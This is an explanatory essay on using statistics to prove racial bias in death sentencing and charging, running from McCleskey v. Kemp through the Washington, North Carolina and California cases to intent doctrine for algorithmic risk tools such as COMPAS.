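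Justice Powell thought that nobody could deduce a consistent state policy from the combined choices of hundreds of juries and scores of prosecutors. A different jury decides each capital case, and the voters of each area elect their own district attorney. An employer, by contrast, makes all of its own choices over the years. Powell's argument would be harder to make if a single program had scored every case.

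Blackmun replied that Powell had overlooked the prosecutor, who decides whether a convicted murderer faces a death sentence at all. Race had an especially strong effect at that stage. The district attorney in Fulton County, where McCleskey was tried, had held the job for 18 years. He testified that his office had no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty and left the choice to individual assistants. Blackmun added that employers also make decisions at several levels.

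Powell's point is a sound objection to an inference about one jury, but it does not explain the pattern. The quirks of hundreds of unconnected juries should roughly cancel out unless the jurors, or the prosecutors who brought the cases, shared some tendency. His point still leaves a court unsure whose purpose it is supposed to find. The dissenters' best answer was to point to the Fulton County district attorney's office, but the data on that office were also the most limited, covering 629 killings and only a few death sentences.

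**Unlimited lawful reasons.** Jurors may spare a defendant because of anything in his character, his background or the crime. Powell therefore thought that capital defendants, unlike prospective jurors or employees, could not be compared by a common standard. Brennan, who wrote the main dissent, answered that a regression need not include every conceivable variable if it includes the major ones, as the Court had said in the 1986 employment case. The number of lawful reasons matters less than Powell implied, because an unrecorded reason could create a false gap only if it was more common in one group of cases, and he did not name such a reason.

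Powell wrote that the state had no practical chance to rebut the statistics, because jurors cannot be called to testify about their motives and it would be improper to make prosecutors defend decisions from years earlier. He added that the state hardly needed to answer, since the record showed a lawful reason for the sentence. McCleskey had committed a crime for which Georgia law allowed the death penalty.

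That explanation applies equally to every eligible murderer whom Georgia spared, so it cannot account for the difference between them and McCleskey. Blackmun also pointed out that the Court had recently held, in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), that a prosecutor who appears to be removing Black people from a jury must give a race-neutral reason. Powell distinguished *Batson* because there a prosecutor answers for his own recent acts and not for those of scores of colleagues. Georgia did try to rebut the study with an expert, and both the district attorney and the assistant who had prosecuted McCleskey gave sworn testimony that race played no part. The two prosecutors could not supply a record of reasons, because the office did not require its lawyers to write them down.

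Powell wrote that because discretion is essential to criminal justice, the Court would demand "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that officials had abused it. Discretion often helps defendants, since a prosecutor can offer a plea bargain and a jury can show mercy that no court may overturn. Where discretion is involved, he declined to assume that an unexplained disparity is "invidious".

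The dissenters thought this got the relation between discretion and bias backwards. Brennan argued that the law gives jurors discretion so that they will treat each defendant as an individual, and a decision influenced by race defeats that purpose. The racial gap lay in the midrange of cases, where discretion was widest. Of the cases Baldus ranked, jurors imposed no death sentences in the 88 least serious and imposed them in 88% of the 58 most serious. Brennan cited Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of American juries, which found that close evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments while they believe they are only resolving doubts. Blackmun objected that the Court usually examines death sentences more closely than other punishments, but here had used the fact that this was a capital case to demand more from the defendant.

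Powell warned that if McCleskey won, there would be no clear limit to similar claims. Prisoners could challenge prison terms, or allege bias based on other minority groups, sex, a lawyer's race or a victim's attractiveness. He thought legislatures were better placed to weigh such studies. Brennan called the worry about further claims a fear of "too much justice". He argued that the claims would not multiply because the Constitution singles out race, death differs from every other punishment, and few litigants could assemble data as good as Baldus's. Justice John Paul Stevens proposed the narrower remedy of limiting the death penalty to the most serious categories of murder, where Baldus had found no racial effect. Powell replied that this would only create a new borderline with its own unexplained differences.

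Powell's last argument concerns the consequences of accepting the evidence, not its strength. The Court had expressed the same worry in *Davis*. A court may reasonably consider such consequences, but the decision did not find that Baldus's statistics were weak.

McCleskey also claimed that Georgia as a whole had discriminated by keeping its death penalty law. Under *Feeney* he would have had to show that legislators kept the law because of its racial effect. His only evidence of that was the study and some Civil War-era laws that the majority considered too old. Barnes and Chemerinsky (2018) argue in *What Can Brown Do for You?* that the intent requirement overlooks unconscious and structural racism, and that Powell's approach to causation would have defeated almost any social science study. The second criticism is fair for a claim about a single death sentence, since no study of many cases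 can reveal one jury's motives. The opinion still allowed regression evidence in employment cases.

Powell retired a few months after the decision. When his biographer, John Jeffries, later asked whether he would change his vote in any case, Powell named *McCleskey v. Kemp*. The Court had split five to four, so changing his vote would have reversed the result. Jeffries also asked whether he now accepted the statistical argument, and Powell said no, although people often cite his remark as a late acceptance of it. He had come to think that he should have voted against the death penalty in every capital case. Georgia executed McCleskey in September 1991.

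### From the group to the person

Brennan argued that the study did reveal something about McCleskey. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in the midrange, where the death-sentencing rate was 34.4% when the victim was white and 14.4% when the victim was Black. At those rates, 1,000 midrange cases with white victims would lead to 344 death sentences, but the same cases with Black victims would lead to only 144. The victim's race therefore decided the outcome in 200 of the 344 death sentences, or 58%. Brennan put it as 20 out of every 34, and concluded that a jury would more likely than not have spared McCleskey if his victim had been Black.

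This figure is the excess fraction, the share of cases with a given outcome that would not have had that outcome without the factor in question. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, so it exceeds 50% exactly when the risk ratio exceeds 2.

| Risk ratio | Excess fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 50% |
| 2.4 (Baldus's midrange) | 58% |
| 4.3 | 77% |

Baldus's 4.3 is an odds ratio, so the last row would apply to Georgia only where death sentences were rare. Brennan also did the calculation for all white-victim cases together. The death-sentencing rate in those cases was 11%, and he estimated that it would have been 5% for equally serious Black-victim cases, which means that 55% of the death sentences would not have been imposed if the victims had been Black.

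The step from these fractions to McCleskey depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that white-victim and Black-victim cases in the midrange were alike in everything else that affected the sentence. An unrecorded difference between them could overturn the conclusion that race was probably decisive much more easily than the conclusion that race mattered. Suppose some unrecorded fact doubled the chance of a death sentence and was present in half of the white-victim cases but only a fifth of the Black-victim ones. Adjusting for it would lower the risk ratio from 2.4 to 1.9 and the excess fraction from 58% to 48%. Race would still have decided nearly half of the death sentences, but McCleskey could no longer say that it probably decided his.

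Chance could also account for the difference between 58% and something below half, though it is very unlikely to have produced the whole gap between white-victim and Black-victim cases. Brennan reported that the midrange contained 326 cases, of which 20% ended in a death sentence. If the two percentages are plain averages over those cases, there were roughly 90 white-victim cases with about 31 death sentences, and 235 Black-victim cases with about 34. Numbers this small are compatible with a risk ratio from about 1.6 to 3.6, which means an excess fraction from about 36% to 73%.

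The calculation also assumes that having a white victim never helped a defendant. If a few juries were harsher because the victim was Black, the true share is higher. For example, if 2 in every 100 midrange defendants would have received death only if the victim was Black, then 22 in every 100, not 20, would have received it only if the victim was white, because the net difference is still 20. The share would then be 22 out of 34.4, or 64%. So if the assumption is wrong, the calculation understates the share, which favours the state.

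The midrange figures also apply to McCleskey only if he was typical of that range. The five levels of seriousness that Baldus called intermediate had death rates from 8% to 41%, so the midrange combined cases with very different risks of a death sentence. Lawyers could have used a narrower comparison, limited to the 17 people whom Fulton County charged with killing a police officer between 1973 and 1979. Only McCleskey was sentenced to death. One other case reached a sentencing hearing, and that defendant, who had killed a Black officer, received life. This is closer to evidence about McCleskey himself than anything in the regression, and it fits Blackmun's argument, but 17 cases with a single death sentence cannot support a reliable estimate.

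Finally, the excess fraction does not match the constitutional standard. Under *Arlington Heights* race need only have been a motivating factor, but the fraction leaves out every case in which race influenced the decision without changing the result. It also counts every way in which the victim's race could change a sentence, whether or not anyone had a racial purpose. Blackmun quoted research by Samuel Gross and Robert Mauro, who suggested that prosecutors with limited money may favour murders that disturb the majority of the community, and that these tend to have white victims. A prosecutor who chooses cases this way produces a racial gap. It is arguable whether he acts "because of" race or "in spite of" the racial effect, and sentencing statistics cannot settle the question.

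### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Even if every assumption held, many lawyers would hesitate to decide a case on a probability of 58%. Two thought experiments explain why.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the first in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, so 501 must have climbed the fence. The organisers issued no tickets and have no other evidence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, which seems to satisfy the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. Otherwise, the organisers could sue all thousand spectators in turn and collect even from the 499 who had paid.

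The blue-bus puzzle grew out of a 1945 Massachusetts case. In the puzzle, a bus injures a driver at night, and she cannot identify it. One company, whose buses are blue, runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people are reluctant to hold the company liable on that figure alone, although they would accept the word of an eyewitness who was right 80% of the time.

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several explanations for this reluctance. One is that the evidence has no connection to what the defendant did. If the spectator had paid, the attendance figures would still have been almost exactly 499 and 501, whereas an honest eyewitness would probably have given different testimony if the bus had been red. Another is that if the blue company must pay for every unidentified accident, its rival never pays and has no reason to drive carefully. A third is that a claimant who offers only a percentage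 may have neglected better evidence, such as the bus timetable.

If McCleskey's twelve jurors had ignored race entirely, Baldus's figures would have been almost exactly the same, because nearly all the data came from other cases. A court that relied on the 58% to find that those jurors discriminated would be treating them as the organisers treat the spectator in Cohen's rodeo example. This is the best defence of Powell's insistence on evidence specific to the case.

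The consequences of a mistake differ, though. A spectator who wrongly loses must pay for something he did not do. If a court had wrongly accepted McCleskey's statistics, no juror would have had to pay anything, and Georgia could have held a new sentencing hearing or left him in prison for life. If it wrongly rejected them, he would die because of his victim's race. Brennan similarly argued that because courts will not convict someone whose guilt is merely more likely than not, they should not execute someone whose sentence was more likely than not irrational.

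### A claim about the system

The comparison changes further if the claim concerns Georgia's death penalty system rather than a particular jury. The rodeo organisers blame one spectator for what 501 people did separately, whereas Georgia chooses the punishment, sets the procedure and carries out the executions, so it is partly responsible for its sentencing pattern. The evidence is also connected to the fact in dispute, because Baldus would probably not have found a gap of that size if race had not influenced Georgia's prosecutors and juries. A blue-bus company would have a good defence to a claim about one unidentified accident, but a poor one to a claim that its buses had crashed twice as often as they should have.

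Courts already treat jury selection this way. In the county that summoned 25 Black jurors and 75 white ones, a neutral method would have summoned about 50 Black jurors. The commissioners passed over 9,975 of the 10,000 eligible Black residents, but only about 25 of those lost a place because of discrimination. None of the 9,975 could show that race was probably the reason, since the chance for each is about one in 400. The statistics would still prove a violation, because the claim is about how the commissioners made the list. A defendant whose jurors came from such a list does not have to show that a fairer jury would have acquitted him. As Blackmun noted, the Court sets aside the conviction without asking whether the discrimination changed the result, and the state may then try the defendant again.

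McCleskey made a claim of this kind under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Brennan argued that in such cases the Court had always asked about the *risk* of an arbitrary death sentence. In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), the Court struck down a death sentence because the state's definition of an especially vile murder was too vague, without asking whether the vagueness had affected Godfrey's own jury. Brennan wrote that McCleskey was the first to support such a challenge with evidence of how a system actually operated, rather than speculation about how it might.

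Even with a system claim, someone must decide which acts belong to the same system. Powell's remarks about separate juries and elected prosecutors matter here, because a single district attorney's office is easier to treat as one actor than a whole state is. A system claim also leaves the problem of remedy. In 1980, when patients could not prove which of many manufacturers had made the pills that injured them, the California Supreme Court let each manufacturer pay in proportion to its market share. A court can divide money that way, but it cannot reduce a death sentence by 58%. If it spared every midrange defendant with a white victim, it would also spare the 42% whom juries would have condemned anyway. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs sparing those defendants against executing others because of their victims' race.

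On the Eighth Amendment claim, Powell accepted that every criminal case carries some risk of racial prejudice and asked at what point that risk becomes unacceptable. He held that the Baldus study had not demonstrated a "constitutionally significant" risk, but he did not say how large a risk would qualify.

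## State laws that let statistics prove bias in sentencing

Powell had written that legislatures were better placed than courts to weigh studies like Baldus's. States could go further than the US Supreme Court by passing a statute or by interpreting their own constitutions as more protective than the federal one. Washington's supreme court relied on its state constitution in 2018, while North Carolina and California each passed a Racial Justice Act.

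### Washington and the Beckett regression

Allen Gregory, a Black man, faced execution in Washington for a 1996 rape and murder in Tacoma. His lawyers relied on a study by the sociologist Katherine Beckett and her colleague Heather Evans. State law required trial judges to file a report on every conviction for aggravated murder, which gave Beckett and Evans a standard record of such cases from 1981 to 2014. After controlling for features of the crime and the defendant, they found that juries choosing between death and life in prison were about 4.5 times as likely to choose death for a Black defendant.

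The 4.5 figure for Washington, like Baldus's 4.3, compares odds. Washington juries that reached the sentencing stage chose death fairly often, so the ratio of probabilities was smaller. If juries had condemned 40% of white defendants, for example, odds 4.5 times as high would mean condemning 75% of comparable Black defendants, less than twice the rate.

The state's expert, Nicholas Scurich, disputed how Beckett and Evans had coded the reports and built their models. The Washington Supreme Court asked its commissioner to gather answers from both sides' experts, and Beckett reran her analysis with corrections and still found an effect of race. In *State v. Gregory* (2018), the justices unanimously held that the death penalty, as Washington administered it, violated the state constitution. In the lead opinion, the justices accepted that experts could still argue about the exact size of the effect.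 They reasoned that Gregory did not need indisputable social science, because whether race had a meaningful influence on death sentences was a legal judgment.

Gregory did not have to show that race had influenced his own jury. The justices treated his claim as a challenge to the sentencing system, as Brennan had wanted to treat McCleskey's, so they converted the sentences of all eight people on the state's death row to life imprisonment.

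### North Carolina's Act and its repeal

North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 let a prisoner have a death sentence reduced to life without parole by proving that race had been a significant factor in death sentencing. The prisoner could use statistics from the county, the prosecutor's district, the judicial division or the whole state. The Act also covered jury strikes, which lawyers use to remove potential jurors, normally without giving a reason.

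Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien, law professors at Michigan State University, studied jury strikes in 173 capital cases from 1990 to 2010. Prosecutors struck about 53% of eligible Black jurors and 26% of the others. The gap remained after the professors controlled for other facts about the jurors, such as doubts about the death penalty.

Jury strikes are better suited to statistical proof than death sentences are. A capital trial produces one sentence but dozens of decisions about jurors, so the study covered more than 7,400 people. Prosecutors also make all the strikes, so a court does not have to find a common purpose among hundreds of separate juries, which was Powell's difficulty with the Georgia evidence.

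In April 2012 Judge Gregory Weeks relied on the study to resentence Marcus Robinson to life. The legislature then amended the Act so that statistics alone were no longer enough. That December Weeks resentenced three other prisoners to life, relying on prosecutors' notes and training materials as well as the statistics. The legislature repealed the Act in 2013. In 2015 the state supreme court set aside Weeks's rulings because he had given the state too little time to answer the study.

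The same court, with different members, ruled in 2020 that the repeal could not cancel claims prisoners had already filed, and it restored the four life sentences. Most people on the state's death row had filed in time. One of them, Hasson Bacote, won a ruling in February 2025 that race had played a significant part in jury selection and death sentencing in Johnston County. Every Black defendant in a capital trial there had been sentenced to death, while white defendants had a better than even chance of avoiding a death sentence. This comparison rests on few people, because a single county holds few capital trials. The ruling did not affect Bacote's punishment, because the governor had commuted his sentence five weeks earlier.

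### What California's Act requires

California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, added section 745 to the state's Penal Code. It covers all crimes, including misdemeanours, and lawmakers later extended it to old convictions. A defendant can base a claim on racist language or conduct by someone involved in the case, or on a racial disparity.

Under subdivision (a)(3), the defendant must show that he faced a more serious charge or conviction than "similarly situated" people of other races whose conduct was similar, and that prosecutors in the same county more often sought or obtained such convictions against people of his race. Subdivision (a)(4) applies a similar test to sentences. One part concerns the race of the victim, so a defendant in McCleskey's position could use the pattern that Baldus found.

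For people to be "similarly situated", the factors relevant to charging and sentencing must be similar, but the people need not be identical. The disparity must be a "significant difference". A court may consider statistical significance, but a defendant can win without it and doesn't need to prove intent.

The prosecution can defeat the claim with race-neutral reasons for the disparity, unless bias also shaped those reasons. For example, a prosecutor might explain a gap by pointing to longer criminal records. The defence could answer that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods had lengthened those records, and the judge would have to consider that evidence. The Act therefore requires courts to decide when a control variable is itself biased, but provides no method for doing so.

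The proof that a defendant needs rises in steps.

| Stage | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the state's records | A plausible factual basis for thinking that a violation could have occurred |
| Prima facie case, which earns a hearing | A "substantial likelihood" of a violation: more than a mere possibility, but less than more likely than not |
| Decision after the hearing | A violation is more likely than not |

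The test in the July 2020 draft was only whether prosecutors more often sought convictions for an offence against people of the defendant's race. Senators added a requirement of similarity that August, first with the words "similar offenses" and then with "similarly situated." In 2022 legislators replaced "similar offenses" with "similar conduct." The legislative record contains no explanation of these changes, or of how much similarity a defendant must prove before getting a hearing.

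### Mosby and the choice of comparison group

That gap in the law became the central dispute in the California Court of Appeal's *Mosby v. Superior Court of Riverside County* (2024). Michael Mosby, who is Black, faced a possible death sentence for a 2014 drive-by killing, and a jury had already convicted him of two other murders. His lawyers submitted several studies of Riverside County, two of which show why the choice of comparison group matters. Marisa Omori compared prosecutors' decisions with the county's adult population, while Nick Petersen compared them with the people charged with murder.

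| | Black | White | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty notices per 100,000 adults, 2016–2021 (Omori) | 6.05 | 0.29 | 21 |
| Share of murder defendants, 2007–2019 (Petersen) | 20% | 25% | |
| Share of defendants who received death penalty notices, 2007–2019 (Petersen) | 39% | 9% | 5.4 |

The last ratio comes from dividing each group's share of notices by its share of murder defendants, which gives 1.95 (39/20) and 0.36 (9/25). The first is 5.4 times the second. The years differ, but the main reason for the drop from 21 to 5.4 is that a much larger share of Black residents faced murder charges. The population figure therefore combines the decision to seek death with what came before it, including who committed killings, whom the police arrested and whom prosecutors charged with murder. The lower figure is better evidence about the decision Mosby was challenging.

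Petersen also controlled for factors such as previous convictions, multiple victims and the use of a gun. The odds that prosecutors would seek the death penalty were still about nine times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

The trial judge accepted that the studies showed a racial disparity but refused a hearing because they did not identify anyone like Mosby whom prosecutors had treated more leniently. Mosby's lawyers then gave examples of killers for whom prosecutors had not sought the death penalty. Ronald Ricks, a white man who the defence said had a previous murder conviction, had fired at people outside a house and killed one of them. Robert Pape had killed three people. The district attorney answered that Ricks had no history of violent crime and that the evidence against Pape was uncertain. The judge also thought the wishes of victims' families might matter, and he again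 refused a hearing.

The appeals court reversed, holding that the prosecution must supply race-neutral reasons and should do so at the hearing. This makes sense, because the judge had in effect settled the dispute about Ricks's record in the prosecution's favour before anyone testified. The court thought that the words "similar conduct" called for some review of the facts of other cases. Because Mosby had supplied those facts, the court left open whether statistics alone could be enough to get a hearing.

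Justice Frank Menetrez, concurring, would have held that statistics can be enough to earn a hearing. He noted that McCleskey's statistics were not enough to win his case, and that California's legislature meant to make relief easier to obtain. If the same kind of evidence could not even earn a hearing, he reasoned, the new law would be narrower than the decision it rejected. He added that a regression already compares similarly situated people, because it compares defendants who share the characteristics in the model. That comparison depends on which characteristics the model includes. Petersen's variables covered the main facts that a prosecutor would cite but omitted others, such as the strength of the evidence.

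The district attorney objected that every defendant in Riverside County could file the same motion with the same figures. They could, but if the county's charging is biased, many of them do have a claim. He also warned that relying on statistics would reward prosecutors for seeking the death penalty against more white defendants. This worry is more serious because a prosecutor could close the gap that way without treating any Black defendant better.

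In *People v. Jimenez* (2025), which concerned murder charges in Santa Clara County, the court rejected a statistical report because it left out relevant data without explanation. As a starting point, the court wanted a defined sample of everyone charged with murder in the period studied, the subset who also faced a special circumstance (an extra allegation that makes death or life without parole possible), and the racial makeup of both groups compared with the general population. It added that judges might need finer detail, such as the type of felony involved.

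### The Windom order and the problem of small samples

By July 2025 trial courts had decided only three disparity claims after a full hearing, according to the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025). One succeeded, in Contra Costa County, where four Black men faced murder charges with a gang special circumstance. Judge David Goldstein used the county's gang murder cases from 2015 to 2022 in his ruling, the Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Court's Order Re* (2023), usually known as the *Windom* order.

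| | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with gang murder | 48 | 41 |
| Also charged with the special circumstance | 30 | 22 |
| Share | 62.5% | 53.7% |

Goldstein found that Black defendants were almost 44% "more likely" to face the special circumstance, and the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code repeats that description. The figure is another odds ratio. The odds were 44% higher for Black defendants (30/18, or 1.67) than for the others (22/19, or 1.16). The probability was only about 16% higher, at 62.5% compared with 53.7%.

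The defence expert testified that a gap this large had only a 5% likelihood of being random, but the numbers in the order do not support that. Random assignment of the 52 special circumstances among the 89 defendants would have given Black defendants 28 on average, two fewer than they received, and 30 or more about 26% of the time. At the same rates, the gap would have reached the usual 5% threshold only with roughly 480 cases.

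The expert also relied on a rule that each of the four groups should contain at least five people. Goldstein noted that the smallest group had 18 and took this as a sign that the sample was large enough to rule out chance. But statisticians use the rule of five to check whether a standard approximation is accurate enough, and meeting it does not show that a particular gap is larger than chance would produce.

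Goldstein then wrote that even if the expert's 5% were too low by a factor of six, race would still be a likelier explanation than chance. Lawyers and scientists often make this mistake. The 5% is meant to be the probability of seeing such a gap if chance alone were at work, not the probability that chance was at work, which also depends on how plausible discrimination was before anyone saw the data.

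The gap was not statistically significant, but the Act does not require significance, so that alone does not make the order wrong. However, Goldstein's own test was whether discrimination was a more likely cause than chance, and these figures give weak support for that. The prosecution gave him little help in assessing them, since it called a forensic accountant and no statistician. Its lawyers argued that the sample was too small, but nobody offered a rival calculation. Three supervising prosecutors testified that they considered the severity of the crime, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence, but the office had no written guidelines and presented no case-by-case reasons. Goldstein dismissed the special circumstances and left the murder charges in place.

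He also had to decide whether the two groups had engaged in similar conduct. Nobody had presented the facts of the 89 cases, and he thought that requiring dozens of small trials would make a violation impossible to prove. He inferred similarity from the charges instead, since every defendant faced the same gang murder allegations. The judges in *Decuir and Mims* (San Francisco, 2023) and *Jenkins* (Orange County, 2025) were stricter. They rejected the experts' methods and faulted the defence for giving no examples of people who had received lighter charges for similar conduct. By the time of the Committee's count, no appeals court had reviewed any of the three rulings on the merits.

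The comparison group in *Windom* may also have been too narrow. Sutton (2025), in *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination*, suggests looking at every case where the evidence would have allowed a gang charge, not only those where prosecutors filed one. If prosecutors were quicker to call a killing gang-related when the suspect was Black, Goldstein's data would miss that disparity.

Sutton mentions the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law that treats a disparity as potentially substantial if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. In *Windom*, 37.5% of Black defendants and 46.3% of the others avoided the special circumstance. The first rate is 81% of the second, so the disparity is also slightly too small to meet that threshold.

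### The legislature's answer

In October 2025 the legislature sided with Menetrez. In the findings of the amending law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1071* (2025), legislators declared that statistical evidence should be enough for a prima facie case and "may suffice" to prove a violation. They left the wording of subdivision (a)(3) unchanged, so defendants must still show similar conduct. Courts give such findings considerable weight, which probably settles the question that *Mosby* left open. The findings do not set a standard for how good the statistics must be.

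A further bill, AB 1958, would have let a defendant rely on statistics or on other evidence without needing both. Its findings cited another appeals decision, *Hernandez v. Superior Court* (2025), for the principle that a court should judge a disparity claim on the totality of the evidence. Courts would have compared groups who "could have been similarly charged", which is close to Sutton's proposal. Prosecutors would have had to prove their race-neutral explanations with actual evidence about their cases.

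The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1958* (2026) summarizes the arguments for and against the bill. Ash Kalra, who wrote both the bill and the original Act, reported that courts had decided only four disparity claims in more than five years and had found one violation. He blamed missing data and unclear standards. The California District Attorneys Association replied that the bill might let information "couched as 'statistics'" escape the usual testing by the opposing side, because there was no agreed dataset or method. It also objected that prosecutors would have to prove a negative and that reopening old cases would hurt victims.

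The first objection has some force after *Windom*, where weak statistics succeeded partly because nobody tested them properly. But the bill would still have let prosecutors call their own expert, and asking them to show why they charged particular people is different from asking them to prove that racism played no part. CalMatters' *AB 1958* (2026) reports that the Assembly refused to pass the bill on May 28, 2026, with 33 votes for and 22 against. It needed 41 votes to pass.

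### The supreme court's first rulings

Four days later the California Supreme Court issued its first interpretations of the Act, in four death penalty appeals. The main dispute was about racist language at trial. In *People v. Bankston*, a prosecutor had compared a Black defendant to a "Bengal tiger". Both sides agreed that the death sentence should be reversed, and the court reversed it but upheld the conviction. The court upheld the death sentences of three other defendants, one of them by four votes to three, and reversed a fifth defendant's whole judgment because of an unrelated error by his lawyer (Ettinger, 2026, *Three of five death sentences affirmed as justices clash*).

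In trials that ended before the Act took effect, courts no longer automatically reverse a judgment because of language that implicitly appeals to racial bias. The judgment stands if the state shows that the language was harmless. The California Courts Newsroom's *California’s Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) notes that two justices thought the court had narrowed the Act contrary to its text and purpose.

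A judge can fairly easily apply a harmlessness test to a remark by reading the transcript and asking whether the rest of the evidence was overwhelming. The test fits a disparity claim badly, because evidence that prosecutors charge Black defendants more harshly is already evidence about the outcome, and a judge can't remove a sentence from the transcript to see what would have happened without it. The rulings on language therefore give little guidance on what makes a difference between groups "significant", how large a sample must be, or how closely the cases must match.

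### County or state

The Act compares defendants within one county, and Ettinger (2026) notes that the California Supreme Court has pointed to the same focus. This makes legal sense because each county elects its own district attorney, and a defendant in Riverside should not win because of decisions made in Los Angeles. It also excludes gaps like Kentucky's, which came from differences between counties.

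Limiting the comparison to one county can leave too few cases. Most of California's 58 counties have too few murders to give a reliable estimate, and *Windom* shows that even a large county may have fewer than a hundred comparable cases in seven years. Adding earlier years helps, but a new district attorney may have changed the policy in the meantime. A researcher could analyse all the counties together, comparing defendants only with others in the same county and then averaging the gaps. That would give a more reliable estimate for the state, but it might hide severe bias in one county if many others had none.

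Small counties may also have no usable records. The disparity claims that got furthest drew on unusually good records. Washington had its judges' reports, Contra Costa's prosecutors had a database that recorded defendants' race, and Riverside's public defenders compiled their own list of cases. A prisoner without a lawyer can seldom draw on such records. In 2024 Justices Goodwin Liu and Kelli Evans described an "impossible catch-22" in which courts reject petitions for lacking data that petitioners need the courts' help to get. Some judges have been more willing to help. A state appeals court ruled in 2026 that figures on murder charges and sentences in Kern County entitled a prisoner to records of plea bargains there, according to Defend Youth Rights' *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026).

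The broadest challenge in California relies on the state constitution and so avoids the county limit. In 2024 the Office of the State Public Defender and several civil rights groups asked the California Supreme Court to end the death penalty statewide because of racial bias. Their petition cited studies finding that courts were 4.6 to 8.7 times as likely to sentence Black defendants to death as other defendants facing similar charges. The case resembles *Gregory* more than *Mosby* because the petitioners challenge the whole system and do not need to explain any individual death sentence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *California's Landmark Racial Bias Challenge to the Death Penalty Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the case had cleared an initial hurdle by the end of August 2026.

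In early December, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a brief concluding that the death penalty violates the state constitution (Urell, 2026, *AG Concludes Racial Bias in the Death Penalty Violates California Constitution*). He cited a review that had found evidence of racial bias (Hoyle, 2026, *California attorney general asks court to rule state's death penalty unconstitutional*). His office will no longer defend the death penalty in court, and district attorneys have condemned the decision (Bilyk, 2026, *Bonta ends defense of CA death penalty over ‘racial bias’*).

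Bonta's filing does not decide the case, but it removes the party that would normally hire an expert to challenge the petitioners' studies. The district attorneys have a reason to take over that role, since they are the ones who seek death sentences. If nobody does, the court could appoint its own expert or have a commissioner question the researchers, as Washington did.

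## Proving intent when the adviser is software

California's Racial Justice Act lets a defendant win without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. But a person who challenges a decision aid under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has to prove intent, which under *Feeney* means showing that somebody acted at least partly because of the harm to a group. Software has no reasons, so the claimant has to look at the reasons of the people behind it.

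### Whose intent could count

The people whose intent might matter include the tool's designer, the officials who buy it, the officials who keep using it after they learn of a disparity, and the employee who enters the data. In *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Brenner, Gersen and colleagues (2020) considered arguments based on the designer's intent and on officials' continued use of the tool, and concluded that neither argument would help many claimants.

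A malicious designer could add points to every Black defendant's score. The intent standard covers this, and anyone able to inspect the program would notice it. A subtler designer could get the same result by altering the training data or the weights, and Brenner and colleagues think the claimant would then need a "smoking gun". Most designers are not malicious. A designer who uses arrest records because they predict new arrests may know that they will raise Black defendants' scores, but *Feeney* protects his choice because he acts in spite of that effect. Many designers also work for private companies, while equal protection binds governments. A company's racial motive would presumably count only if officials shared it or knowingly went along with it.

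Officials who buy a tool may leave better evidence of intent, because they often set the cut-off score for "high risk" as well, and they may record their reasons for both choices in memos and minutes. Suppose a county lowers its cut-off from 7 to 5 just after a consultant reports that most of the people newly flagged will be Latino. The timing is the sort of evidence that *Arlington Heights* allows, and a claimant could use it even if the vendor kept its code secret. *Feeney* still protects the county if it would have lowered the cut-off regardless of who was flagged.

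Brenner and colleagues describe an argument they call "intent by continued use". Officials who know that a tool discriminates and keep using it perpetuate the discrimination, which means they endorse it and therefore intend it. The last step fails under *Feeney*, because knowing about a harm is not the same as wanting it. In 2013, a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument for intent in a case about prisoners still serving sentences under crack cocaine penalties that Congress had since reduced, but the full court reversed the decision seven months later.

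A Wisconsin prisoner made a stronger version of the claim, alleging that officials kept using COMPAS in parole decisions although they knew it was biased against Black people, and that they would not pay the developer for a corrective upgrade. In March 2020 a federal judge declined to dismiss the claim at the outset. Refusing to buy a known fix makes the harm harder to excuse, but saving money is still a motive unrelated to race.

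Intentional discrimination by the employee who enters the data is easy to overlook. One item on the COMPAS questionnaire asks whether the screener suspects that the person belongs to a gang. A screener who answers yes because the person is Black has discriminated intentionally. The tool stores the answer but not the reason for it, and the answer then influences the score given to a judge or parole board.

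Brenner and colleagues would instead model the procedure on *Batson*. Before *Batson*, a defendant could not make a prosecutor explain his strikes of jurors without showing that prosecutors removed Black jurors in case after case. Now suspicious strikes in the defendant's own case are enough. A defendant with a risk score would present the tool's questions that correlate with race, along with data showing that the tool overestimates the risk of minority defendants. The state would then have to explain the scores.

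At the end of this process, the state would answer that it uses the tool because it predicts reoffending, and under *Feeney* a judge who believed this would have to find no discriminatory purpose. The proposal therefore changes who must produce evidence more than what counts as a violation. It would still help a defendant whose state had never checked whether the tool worked. Brenner and colleagues see more room for challenges under state constitutions. In New Jersey, a prosecutor defending a jury strike must give a genuine and reasonable ground for thinking the particular juror might be biased. An equivalent rule for risk scores would require a reason for thinking the particular defendant was dangerous or likely to flee.

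### McCleskey's premises applied to software

Justice Powell refused to infer intent from Baldus's figures partly because of how juries work, but several of his premises do not hold for a risk score.

A county that uses one tool scores everyone with the same weights, so his point about separate juries does not apply to the scores. It still applies to the final decisions, because many judges make them.

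He also thought that the lawful reasons for a sentence were too numerous to compare. COMPAS calculates its risk score from six inputs, and its longer assessment of risks and needs uses 137. A fact that isn't an input can't have affected the calculation, so an expert who has all the inputs avoids the missing-variable objection that defeated Wolfgang's study. A language model that reads a police report is harder to analyse, since any word might affect its output, but the agency can at least save the report.

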